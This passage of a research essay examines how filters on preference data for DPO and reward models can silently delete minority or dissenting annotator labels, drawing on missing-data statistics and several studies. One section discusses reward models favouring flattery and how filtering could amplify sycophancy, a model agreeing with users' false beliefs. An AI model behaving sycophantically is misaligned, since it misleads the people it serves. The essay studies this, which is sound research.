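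A margin rule can remove preferences even when the margin doesn't come from the model being trained. The safety pipeline in *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) scores each response for risk and keeps a pair only if the two scores are far enough apart. A second filter drops the pair if the preferred response is too risky. The stated aim is to stop the model learning to rank harmful outputs, which is reasonable. But the second filter also removes judgements that one bad answer is less bad than another, such as a preference for dangerous instructions with a warning over the same instructions without one. A model trained on the remaining pairs gets no direct evidence about what to do when every available answer is somewhat harmful.

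Rules that keep only small gaps have the opposite effect and remove settled preferences, those the model already fits by a wide margin. Removing them may do harm even though the model has already learned them. When Oh and colleagues trained reward models only on labels that the general model contradicted, without the extra weighting, accuracy on all of a country's pairs fell from 58.6% to 46.9% for the OpenAssistant model and from 62.6% to 39.1% for Tülu 3. Guessing would give 50%. Without the ordinary pairs to maintain them, the settled preferences partly reversed. The experiment used reward models, and its rule kept only contradictions, so a filter that keeps genuine borderline cases may do less damage. The experiment is still close to the rule that Qi and colleagues used.

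Some pipelines remove the pairs with the lowest and highest margins. *P²-DPO* (2026), a method for reducing hallucination, starts with 5,733 pairs that the model generated and keeps those whose margins fall in the central 95%, between −0.174 and +0.208. This removes a few of the strongest contradictions and a few of the most settled preferences. The pipeline also discards a pair if either response has high perplexity, which means that a language model assigns the text low probability. High perplexity often indicates garbled text, but dialect or a mixture of two languages could also cause it, and the filter would then drop the pair whichever response people preferred.

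### Responses and situations that never enter the data

When the model writes its own candidates, a preference can be lost before any responses are labeled. Suppose the model gives a detailed medical answer 1% of the time. If the pipeline samples 12 responses per prompt, only 11% of prompts will have at least one detailed answer among the candidates. With four responses per prompt, the figure is 4%. The detailed answer must also receive the highest or lowest score to enter the training pair. The dataset could therefore contain very little evidence of a preference for detailed answers, even if every reader in the target population had that preference.

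A later margin filter removes remaining pairs classified as uninformative, but the team can still inspect them. Responses that the model never wrote leave no record, so a count of deleted labels would not include them.

Filtering prompts removes whole situations, along with every preference about how to handle them. Djuhera and colleagues, for example, filtered prompts by quality. In HelpSteer, one of their source datasets, 35% of the prompts fell below the cutoff, often because they lacked context or left the user's intention unclear. Reasoning prompts made up 19.0% of the largest source dataset but 5.8% of the first filtered mixture, and only 9.2% of the final one, even after the team added more. Part of this drop came from combining several datasets, not from the filter.

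People who write vague prompts may well be more likely to be using a second language, to be upset, or not to know the technical name for their problem. These users might also have distinctive preferences, for example about whether the model should guess what they mean or ask. Djuhera and colleagues counted tasks and didn't record who wrote the prompts, so this remains a guess. They found that winning responses generally got higher scores when the prompt was better written. Removing pairs whose winning response has a low score would therefore remove many of the vague prompts, even in a pipeline with no explicit prompt filter.

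Among these exclusions, researchers have measured only the share of labels that a model contradicts, including by country, and the change in the mix of tasks. The rest can be deduced from the rules. For example, a margin cut removes labels on which the model is indifferent, and self-written candidates leave out responses the model never writes. But these sources don't count how many of the lost labels expressed a value that some group holds.

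### What the selecting models favour

A rule that deletes contradictions will delete different values depending on which model does the scoring. Reward models are usually built from general language models and seem to keep some of their leanings. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading reward models with questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score of every possible one-word answer. Reward models built on Llama ranked words about agency, such as "success" and "capability", higher than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about communion (close relationships with others), such as "love" and "friends", higher.

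The team then trained reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same settings and the same roughly 77,000 preference pairs. The gap between them narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. In further runs, about 100,000 pairs removed most of the difference, but that wasn't enough for models built on Qwen. A gap also remained between two reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, although that group's method may preserve more of the base model's tendencies.

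The tests used single words, so applying their results to a preference filter is an inference. If they carry over, a Llama-based filter would probably contradict more of the labels favouring advice to stay close to family over advice to take a distant job, and a Gemma-based filter would contradict more of the labels favouring the distant job. The size of the effect on real pairs is unknown.

Which preferences a filter removes also depends on the score it uses. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the base models' own log-probabilities, so a pipeline that rewards a response for being probable under the current model would inherit that difference directly. Filters based on the implicit reward margin may be less exposed to this bias than filters that use a separate reward model, because a leaning that the trained model shares with its reference cancels out of the margin.

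There is also evidence that reward models match some groups' opinions better than others'. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven open reward models score each possible answer to 493 questions from American opinion surveys, turned the scores into a distribution of opinions for each model, and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. How closely the opinions matched overall depended mostly on the reward model, but the models tended to rank the groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views were among the worst matched.

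If that order holds, switching reward models may leave the same groups with the most contradicted labels. Asking the model to adopt a group's point of view doesn't seem to help much either. Elle tried three ways of describing the group in the prompt, and most reward models matched the groups better without these descriptions.

This finding is tentative for two reasons. The models are old, with most of the results dating from the third quarter of 2024. The method itself may also produce some of the ranking. When a reward model's scores are close together, they imply a nearly flat distribution of opinions, which is more similar to the answers of a group that disagrees than to those of a group that mostly gives the same answer. This could push groups with strong shared views towards the bottom of the ranking whatever the reward model favours.

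The clearest evidence on style comes from pairs of answers that differ in one feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that they were longer, more structured, more flattering, vaguer or heavier in jargon. It then compared the choices of reward models and language-model judges with the majority vote of three people. The models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. For reward models, the rate was lowest for structure, at about 15%, and exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness. Language-model judges preferred the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

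The result for jargon reverses the medical example. The reward models favoured technical language more than people did, so filtering with one of them would probably keep the physician's label and put at risk the label from the patient who wanted plain words. The margin rule would be the same in both cases, so someone who knows the rule but not the scoring model can be wrong about whose label it removes.

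In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most of them near the top of current rankings, and found a similar problem with admissions of doubt. When they added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. Given two versions of the same wrong answer, all five models scored the confident one higher. Wanting a model to say when it is unsure is a common preference, and a reader who holds it would therefore often give labels that these reward models contradict.

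Their results for length were less uniform. An older reward model gave wordy answers higher scores, while several newer ones gave them lower scores, sometimes enough to rank a concise wrong answer above a longer correct one. This difference may help explain why Gao and colleagues and Ko and colleagues reported opposite effects on length from similar margin cuts, though neither team tested this.

### Minority labels after ordinary training

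Even without a filter, preference training makes minority labels look like mistakes. In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) built a dataset from international survey questions. For each question, GPT-3.5 wrote responses expressing the respondents' different opinions. The team sampled the winning opinion in each pair in proportion to a country's survey answers and picked the losing opinion at random. They then trained two small models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, with ordinary DPO and tracked the signed margins on held-out pairs.

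Margins rose for pairs whose winner expressed the most common opinion. For pairs whose winner expressed the least common one, they stayed negative and kept falling. ("Minority" here means people who hold a rare opinion on a given question, who may belong to any demographic group.)

Even a correct fit would produce part of this result, which Yao and colleagues interpret as a failure of DPO. In one of the survey questions they use, 56% of people said the European Union was doing a somewhat good job of responding to climate change, and 8% said it was doing a very bad job. If the losing opinions are drawn evenly, a perfectly fitted Bradley–Terry model gives a margin of log(8/56), or −1.95, to a label that prefers "very bad" to "somewhat good". That label's loss is 2.08, so a rule that removes labels with a loss above 1 would delete it.

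The model does seem to have gone beyond a correct fit. The team measured the distance between the opinions the model expressed and those in the survey, where zero is a perfect match. For the larger model and the American data, this distance was 0.12 after ordinary fine-tuning on examples and 0.35 after DPO. The team's own method, Group Distributional Preference Optimization, first trains the model to predict how opinions are distributed and then trains its preferences separately for each opinion. With this method, the distance was 0.07, and margins rose for both common and rare opinions.

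Both models are tiny by current standards, and a language model wrote the responses, so the effect may differ in size in other settings. The sign of the margins should stay the same, because it follows from the arithmetic of a divided population. Oh and colleagues saw something similar with human labels. After they trained the OpenAssistant reward model on all of a country's pairs, it still agreed with only 27% of the test labels that the original model had contradicted.

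The order of steps therefore matters. If a team runs DPO, scores the data with the resulting model and then deletes the pairs with negative margins, the filter will tend to remove the minority side of every question on which people disagree, even if the model has learned the population's preferences perfectly.

### Whether a filter could reverse a trait

In the examples so far, deleting the minority's labels strengthens a majority preference. In some cases, deleting a few labels might also change whether the model learns to favor or avoid a trait. This is an inference from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), which didn't study filters.

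Their subject is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They compare responses that agree with the belief and responses that correct it, and ask when a learned reward will be higher on average for agreement. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the labels, the answer depends on the sign of

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(\text{agreeing response wins})}{P(\text{correcting response wins})}\right]$$

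where the average runs over pairs with one response of each kind. Because this is an average of log-odds, a lopsided pair counts for much more than a close one. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement can win nearly all the comparisons and still end up with the lower average reward, provided that it loses a few of them overwhelmingly.

Suppose that in 95% of pairs the agreeing response is harmless flattery and wins 55% of the time, which gives log-odds of +0.20. In the other 5% it endorses something dangerous, such as stopping a prescribed medicine, and wins only 1% of the time, which gives −4.60. The average is

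$$0.95 \times 0.20 - 0.05 \times 4.60 = -0.04$$

so the learned reward slightly favours correction, even though agreement wins 52% of all comparisons. If a filter removes the dangerous 5%, the average becomes +0.20 and the reward favours agreement.

Two opposite kinds of filter could remove pairs whose labels favour correction over agreement. If the scoring model leans towards agreement, as the language-model judges in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues did, it may contradict these labels, and a filter that removes high-loss pairs will then delete them. If the scoring model gets these pairs right by a wide margin, a filter that keeps only pairs with small score gaps will delete them as already learned.

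Shapira and colleagues show that gentle optimisation against the reward in later training increases sycophancy when the average reward gap favours agreement and reduces it when the gap favours correction. They also tested public reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. When they sampled several responses and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

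Applying this theorem to filtering requires one more assumption. Once filtering removes every comparison involving dangerous agreement, the labels no longer determine its reward, so the model has to extrapolate. The sign of that reward reverses only if the model treats dangerous agreement much like harmless agreement. That seems plausible for a model that has learned "agreeing is good" as a general pattern, but it would take an experiment to know.

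Under the theorem, a strongly held preference also counts for less than it might seem to. A lopsided pair is one on which nearly all annotators give the same answer. A small group with intense feelings doesn't create such a pair if everyone else disagrees, because each label counts once however strongly the annotator feels. Suppose 5% of annotators reject agreement 99% of the time on every pair, while the rest favour it 55% of the time. Then 52% of the labels on each pair favour agreement, and the log-odds are +0.09. Deleting the group's labels raises the log-odds to +0.20, which strengthens the preference for agreement but doesn't reverse it. If the group made up 10% of annotators, only 49.6% of the labels would favour agreement, and deleting the group's labels would change the log-odds from negative to positive.

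## Telling a mistaken label from a dissenting one

Deleting minority labels is a loss only if the annotators meant them. Developers who filter usually assume that a label the model strongly contradicts is a mistake, such as a wrong click, a misread prompt or a random choice. If so, removing the pair brings the data closer to what people want.

A label is mistaken if the annotator would withdraw it after a second look, and dissenting if they would stand by it even though the model or the majority contradicts it. Both kinds can have a signed margin of −2, so the margin alone can't distinguish them.

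### The case for noise

People who label preference data often disagree. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites early findings that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time and that OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

The team also trained ten reward models on Anthropic's human comparisons, shuffling the training order each time, and averaged the ten margins for each pair. About a quarter of the averages were negative, even though the models had trained on those labels. GPT-4 then relabelled the validation data. It agreed with the human label on 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest averages, 54% of those with averages near zero, and 16% of the 500 with the lowest. Reward models trained only on the pairs with the lowest averages did worse than guessing, and reversing those labels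 improved the models.

Some individual labels also look plainly wrong, and probably few readers would defend them. Gao and colleagues print the three pairs with the highest loss in a dataset of about 7,000. One prompt asks the model to punctuate a short phrase about a ferry trip. The response labelled worse does so and stops, while the one labelled better adds a long travel advertisement. Another prompt asks for a choice between "yes", "no" and "impossible to say". The response labelled worse is "Yes", and the one labelled better is a gushing paragraph that opens with "Oh my gosh!"

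This and the benchmark gains from filtering make a reasonable case, but the agreement rates support it less than they seem to. If every pair splits annotators 84 to 16, two randomly chosen annotators agree 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of the time. That split could occur because everyone prefers the same response but chooses the other by mistake 16% of the time, or because 16% of people firmly prefer the other response and nobody makes mistakes.

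The relabelling experiment has a similar weakness. GPT-4 also cleaned Wang and colleagues' validation set, so changing a label to match GPT-4 tends to raise the score whether or not the crowdworker was wrong.

### Flipped labels and larger models

If hard pairs are mostly mislabelled, reversing their labels should repair the damage they do. Gao and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They sorted the pairs from easy to hard, flipped the labels of the hardest 40%, and trained on the result. Performance still fell when training reached the hard pairs. Changing the learning rate didn't prevent the drop, and neither did mixing random pairs into each batch so that the model never saw only hard ones. On UltraFeedback, flipping the labels that an outside reward model contradicted raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by only 0.6 points for Mistral and 0.4 for Llama.

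The team proposes that the hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. To test this, it trained Qwen models of three sizes on growing shares of the data, starting with the easiest pairs, and fitted a curve to each model's scores. The curves peaked at 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion one and 81% for the 14-billion one. The examples around the point where performance began to fall also fit this explanation, because their labels were correct but the prompts required long addition or translation from Japanese into Filipino.

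Excluding such pairs lowered the Mistral model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 30.4% after ordinary DPO to 14.5% after training on the easiest half. Keeping 60% of the pairs raised the score to 28.6%. Part of the drop came from correct answers in the wrong format, and the other three models lost much less, but the discarded pairs evidently contained something useful.

Flipping the hardest labels did not help, but this does not show that the hard pairs express minority values. The result is evidence against most of the labels being mistaken, though many still could be. If 30% were wrong, flipping them all would leave 70% wrong. The result is also evidence against most of them being dissent. Reversing a minority label produces the majority's label, so if most were dissent, a judge with common tastes should have preferred the model trained on the flipped labels.

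The model-size result also doesn't show whether a label is mistaken or dissenting. A larger model might handle harder arithmetic, learn that preferences depend on who is asking, or memorise a wrong label without its other answers changing. Language models supplied the ratings in both datasets, so there were no human raters whose values the labels could express.

Pairs with small score gaps are more likely to be uninformative, but they can still help training. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) grouped UltraFeedback pairs into three levels by the gap between the two responses' ratings and ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from each level. Results worsened as the gap shrank. The team then ran DPO only on pairs with a gap of at least 0.5 and used the preferred responses from the other 7,387 pairs for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This combination beat DPO alone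 on three benchmarks judged by language models.

However, supervised fine-tuning discards the comparison, because it trains the model to imitate the preferred response and ignores the other. When two responses have nearly equal ratings, both may be good answers, so the gain shows that the texts are worth keeping but not that their labels carry information about what anyone prefers.

### What annotators disagree about

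Datasets in which several people labelled the same pair give better evidence about people. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two of these in *Diverging Preferences*. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if its annotators disagreed about the winner, unless the annotators expressed only ties or slight preferences. In MultiPref 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2 24% did. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator on each side considered their choice significantly better, which is hard to explain by indifference.

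To find out why people disagreed, the team read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of the researchers then classified 50 more pairs from each. A pair could belong to several categories, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
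| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety of the advice | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors or degenerate text in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences cause most of the disagreement, and that factors such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt influence more than 75% of it. The last row covers pairs in which a response contains an error. One annotator may have missed the error and another may have noticed it but considered it minor, so the row doesn't measure careless annotation.

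This is good evidence against treating disagreement as noise by default. But it doesn't show that the labels are dissenting ones, because the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the pairs. People may disagree because two answers differ in length, but an annotator with no view about length might also have picked one at random.

Reward models detect dissent poorly, which is a reason not to leave the decision to them. In the same study, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a developer could find contested pairs by looking for small reward gaps, using a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, because they favoured one response about as decisively when people disagreed as when they agreed. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's didn't fix this. Models that predict a spread of rewards for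 each response did better, but the best scores were only 0.62 and 0.65.

Work on majority voting supports the same conclusion, with similar limits. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) uses social media posts that three people each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. In 43% of the test posts with any disagreement, the annotators split only between "hateful" and "offensive". They also highlighted the words behind their decisions. In 58% of the pairs who labelled one of these posts differently, more than half of the words highlighted by either person were highlighted by both, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. Such overlap is unlikely if one of them had misread the post. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge, however, that three labels per post can't distinguish a different threshold for hate from noise.

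Forcing people to choose one response can also make them reject another that they find acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let 20 Malaysian participants accept or reject each of three responses to a prompt independently, with three people judging each prompt. For 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two responses won majority approval. For example, a question about the year of Malaysia's independence has two defensible answers: 1957, when Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

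The headline figure is less striking given that participants accepted 65% of all the responses. Random acceptance at that rate would still have left about 80% of prompts with two or more responses that had majority approval. The participants' short justifications are more convincing, since some participants gave coherent local or practical reasons for accepting a response that a single-winner rule would discard. Two opposite labels for a preference pair may therefore both be right.

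In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite. They point to decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, then gave nearly unrelated answers when asked again months later. Other people form a preference on the spot, so the wording or order of the options affects it. Ghafouri and colleagues think these problems are most likely on value-laden questions, where researchers also hope to find dissent.

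They also found that inconsistent annotators don't just add random errors that cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. This supports checking annotators for consistency, but it also shows how much the check can change the result. Excluding inconsistent annotators is itself a selection rule, and a developer should know who it would exclude before applying it.

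### The limit of a single label

More data of the same kind won't settle the question if each pair has only one label. Luo and colleagues, whose method gives less weight to labels that the model contradicts, prove a limit on what such a label can reveal. They suppose that the analyst already knows the true margin *d* between the two responses, and needs only to decide whether a label reports the annotator's preference or its reverse. If both are equally likely beforehand, the lowest possible error rate is

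$$e = \frac{1}{1 + e^{|d|}}$$

The best strategy is to call a label reversed whenever it contradicts the margin. It fails when a faithful label favours the less likely response, which the Bradley–Terry model allows. The error rate is 50% at a margin of zero, 27% at 1, 12% at 2 and 2% at 4. For pairs with margins below some fixed bound, collecting more pairs never reduces this error, because each new pair adds another label that may or may not be reversed.

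Reversed labels are usually rarer than faithful ones, which makes it harder to justify deletion. Suppose that 10% of labels are reversed and that one label contradicts a margin of 2. The chance that it is reversed is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.88}{0.10 \times 0.88 + 0.90 \times 0.12} \approx 45\%$$

so a filter that deletes such labels removes more faithful ones than reversed ones. At a margin of 4 the figure rises to 86%. To be nearly certain of classifying every label correctly, the proof requires every margin to exceed the logarithm of the number of pairs. For 20,000 pairs that is about 10, or odds of roughly 20,000 to 1 on each comparison.

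In practice the true margin is also unknown. When Luo and colleagues reversed 10–30% of the labels in their language-model experiment at random, their method flagged about 30% of the reversed labels and 11–13% of the others. At most half of the flagged labels were ones the team had reversed. (Some of the rest may have been mistakes already present in UltraFeedback.)

Dissent makes the problem harder, because a model that assumes one true preference per pair cannot represent it. A group of physicians who always prefer the detailed answer would look like annotators whose labels were reversed whenever an answer was technical. Luo and colleagues note that when reversals depend on a feature, even a minority of reversed labels can push the first fit in the wrong direction, and their method may not correct it afterward. They add that estimating partial reliability for individual labels requires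 repeated annotations or some further assumption.

Asking the same person to compare the same two answers again can distinguish a mistaken label from a dissenting one. Suppose that 12% of labels favour the detailed answer over the short one. This could happen because everyone prefers the short answer but chooses the wrong one by mistake 12% of the time, or because 12% of people firmly prefer the detailed answer. In the first case, those who chose the detailed answer will choose it again only 12% of the time, while in the second they will choose it every time.

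### Asking again

People don't always make the same choice when they judge the same pair of responses twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared answers to their own past questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

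A repeat rate of 68% would result if people picked the response they prefer with a fixed probability of about 80% each time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. This estimate is rough because very few people were tested and some of them may have switched to "about the same". It suggests that a person can choose against their own preference one time in five, so one changed answer doesn't prove that the first was a mistake.

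On other tasks, people can be consistent with themselves while disagreeing with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. Yet agreement between annotators about similarity of meaning was only 0.33, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Similarity ratings may be steadier than preferences, however.

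The practical test is therefore to ask the original annotators again about a random sample of the pairs a filter would delete, and to show the same pairs to other people from the same group. The table shows the expected answers for a physician who chose the detailed answer, assuming that people choose the response they prefer 80% of the time and that readers outside medicine prefer the short answer. In the first three rows, other physicians also prefer the short answer.

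| Reason for the first label | Same physician chooses detailed again | Other physicians choose detailed | Other readers choose detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| No real preference | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| A personal taste | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| A preference physicians share | 80% | 80% | 20% |

A majority vote of all readers would discard the label in every row. This would be a mistake when the label reflects a shared preference, which has high figures in the first two columns, whereas a slip has low figures in both. A personal taste also produces a dissenting label, but that label is weak evidence of what physicians as a group prefer.

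Under these assumptions, each time the physician chooses the detailed answer again, the odds that the label reflects a stable preference rather than a slip are multiplied by four, so three such choices multiply them by 64. At least two repeats are worth collecting, even if the aim is only to estimate the share of dissent among deleted labels. If half the annotators choose their original response again on a single repeat, the labels could be half slips and half dissent, or the annotators could have had no preference in any of the pairs. With two repeats, the share who choose their original response both times would be 34% in the first case and 25% in the second.

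Annotators shouldn't see the model's choice when asked to label a pair again, because people who check a machine's suggestion tend to confirm it. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem through a review of 346 papers on annotation. It also reports that workers in insecure jobs often give the answer they think the client wants, for fear of losing pay. An annotator may therefore change an answer only because being asked again seems to hint that the first one was wrong. Mixing in pairs that the filter kept, and paying the same whatever the answer, should reduce this pressure.

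Asking annotators for their reasons also helps. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each label. In a second round they judged all 1,933 combinations of label and explanation, including their own, without knowing who had written them. An annotator who rejects their own earlier explanation has in effect withdrawn the label. If they still accept it and others do too, the label probably reflects a legitimate reading. The procedure would carry over to choosing between two chatbot answers, although the standards for that task are less clear.

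Asking annotators the same question again won't reveal a misunderstanding they hold consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues give an example in which some annotators take "helpful" to mean informative and others take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each annotator will repeat their choices, and if a whole group reads the instruction the same way, its members will also agree with one another. Annotators' explanations of their choices may reveal the misunderstanding. The choice of group matters too, since a preference that medical specialists share could look like a personal taste if the developer asks physicians in general.

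This test combines parts that researchers have tried separately, but none of their studies applied them to pairs that a preference filter had deleted. It also requires records of who labelled each pair, and annotators whom the developer can still reach. If the original annotators are unavailable, labels from other members of their group can still reveal a shared preference, but they can't distinguish a mistake from a personal preference. UltraFeedback has no human annotators to ask again because its ratings came from GPT-4. Asking GPT-4 again would measure how much its ratings vary between runs, so finding out whether a deleted pair held a dissenting view would require new labels from people.

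## Checking whether the selection can be ignored

Asking annotators again takes time and money, so a developer should first check whether the filter could have biased the data. Some filters discard thousands of pairs without distorting the data. Selection is ignorable when an analyst can ignore it and still get the right estimate. Statisticians worked out when this holds long before language models, for problems such as surveys with unanswered questions and trials that patients left early.

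### Three ways to lose a label

*Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) gives two conditions that together are enough to ignore the selection in maximum likelihood estimation, which includes DPO. First, the data must be missing at random, which means that, given the values that remain, the probability of the gaps is the same whatever the missing values were. Second, the parameters of the process that removes data must be distinct from those the analyst wants to estimate, so that no value of one rules out a value of the other.

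A filter usually meets the condition on parameters easily, because a rule whose formula, cutoff and scoring model are recorded leaves nothing to estimate. If the data aren't missing at random, the analyst generally has to model the removal process too. Little, Rubin and Zangeneh (2017) warn in *Conditions for ignoring the missing-data mechanism in likelihood inferences for parameter subsets* that this can be challenging and that the data often provide little information about the parameters of that process.

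To apply these ideas to preference pairs, treat the prompt and both responses as known for every pair, and the label as the value that can go missing. (The developer often still has the deleted labels on disk, unlike a survey researcher, but training proceeds as if they didn't exist.) There are then three kinds of missing data:

| Kind | What the chance of survival depends on | Example | Effect on the labels |
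|---|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing about the pair | A lottery keeps 70% of pairs | Fewer labels, with the same split on average |
| Missing at random | The prompt and the responses | The filter keeps pairs whose responses differ in length by at least 50 words | The right split for any given texts, but a different mix of texts |
| Missing not at random | The label, even once the texts are known | The filter keeps pairs with a positive signed margin | The wrong split |

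The name of the middle kind, "missing at random", is misleading, since a length rule isn't random. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) found in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* that statisticians had used the term inconsistently. They describe two researchers discussing a dataset with no missing values. One called it missing at random, but the other disagreed because the process could have removed a value based on what the value was. The second researcher's stricter reading is better for judging a filter, since a margin cut that deletes nothing this month may delete hundreds of dissenting labels next month.

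### The condition for preference pairs

DPO predicts the label from the texts and doesn't try to predict the texts themselves. Its data therefore only need to have the right split of labels for each prompt and pair of responses. Write *L* for the label and *S* for whether the pair survives. The condition is

$$S \perp L \mid x, y_1, y_2$$

Given the prompt and both responses, whether the filter kept the pair must be independent of which response won. According to a 2014 theorem by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues, restated in *Information Theoretic Measures of Causal Influences during Transient Neural Events* (2022), this kind of independence is necessary and sufficient for recovering a conditional probability from the selected data alone, under standard assumptions.

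Bayes' rule shows why. Let *q*₁ be the retention probability when response 1 is the labelled winner, and *q*₂ the retention probability when response 2 is. Then

$$\frac{P(y_1 \text{ wins} \mid \text{kept})}{P(y_2 \text{ wins} \mid \text{kept})} = \frac{P(y_1 \text{ wins})}{P(y_2 \text{ wins})} \times \frac{q_1}{q_2}$$

The split is right only if *q*₁ and *q*₂ are equal, which the swap test checks. If they differ, the filter adds an error of log(*q*₁/*q*₂) to the margin that best fits the data. A rule that keeps one label twice as often as the other shifts the margin by 0.69. Collecting more pairs through the same filter makes the estimate of the margin more precise but doesn't reduce this error.

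*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) states nearly the same condition for a different task, ranking language models from human comparisons. Frauen and colleagues assume that labels are missing at random given the prompt and that every pair of models has some chance of being compared. If either assumption fails, they write, no method can guarantee an unbiased estimate without further assumptions or information.

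A filter based on the loss of the labelled pair breaks the condition. If the margin is *m*, the label has loss log(1 + *e*^−*m*) and the opposite label would have loss log(1 + *e*^*m*). These differ by *m*, so the two labels have the same loss only when the model is indifferent.

A hard cut can still be harmless on questions where it keeps both labels. The cut at a loss of 1 from the earlier example keeps both when the margin is between −0.54 and +0.54. Outside that range, it keeps only the label the model agrees with. If the cutoff is below 0.69, the loss of an indifferent model, the cut never keeps both labels.

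### Rules that depend on the label indirectly

A rule that uses only the size of the margin treats both labels alike, as long as the scoring model is fixed before anyone knows the label. If the scoring model has trained on the pair, the label has already influenced the margin.

Suppose a model favours the short medical answer by 1.0 before it trains on a particular pair. Training raises that lead to 1.3 if the label is for the short answer and lowers it to 0.7 if the label is for the detailed one. A filter that keeps only leads of 1 or less will then delete the pair in the first case and keep it in the second, so the selection depends on the label even though the filter's formula doesn't include it. Gao and colleagues avoided this dependence by scoring each pair with models that hadn't trained on it, but their selection still wasn't ignorable because their score was the loss, which is calculated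 from the label.

Training the scoring model on other pairs is less of a problem, because Rubin's condition allows selection to depend on labels that remain in the dataset. A team can label one batch, train a model on it, and use that model to choose which pairs to label next. But if the team later discards the first batch, the selection depends on missing labels and the guarantee no longer holds.

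The early Anthropic rule that dropped weakly held preferences passes the swap test, but the strength of a preference can be related to the label. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer the short answer, 30 of them weakly, and 40 prefer the detailed answer, four of them weakly. The rule keeps 30 labels for the short answer and 36 for the detailed one, so the minority preference becomes the majority. In a real dataset, the rule could favor either side. The swap test is therefore conclusive only when the rule uses nothing beyond the texts, the label and a fixed model.

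### Annotator traits that nobody recorded

A selection rule that uses only the texts meets the condition for each exact prompt and pair of responses. But most prompts appear in a dataset only once or a few times, so a model has to learn from groups of similar prompts. A filter can change the mix of people who labeled such a group.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar analyse this problem by treating preference learning as causal inference. The texts play the part of a treatment in a medical trial, and the label is the outcome. Each person has a potential label for every pair of responses they might have judged, but the data contain only the labels for pairs they did judge. Three assumptions are enough to estimate the average potential label from the recorded ones:

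- Consistency: the recorded label is the person's potential label for the texts they judged.
- Unconfoundedness: which texts a person judges is unrelated to their potential labels.
- Positivity: every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing.

Unconfoundedness fails when people write their own prompts, as many chatbot users do when they supply preference data. In the example of medical experts and untrained users, expertise affects both the questions people ask and the answers they prefer, so the labels on niche questions come mostly from experts. A model trained on these labels may answer a worried patient's niche question with jargon.

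Filtering can make this worse. Suppose 1,000 people each ask about a drug and choose between a short answer and a detailed one. The 200 physicians prefer the detailed answer 80% of the time, and the 800 patients prefer it 30% of the time, so it wins 40% of the comparisons. A filter then removes unclear prompts without looking at any label, keeping 90% of the physicians' prompts but only 30% of the patients':

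| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 200 | 180 |
| Patients | 800 | 240 |
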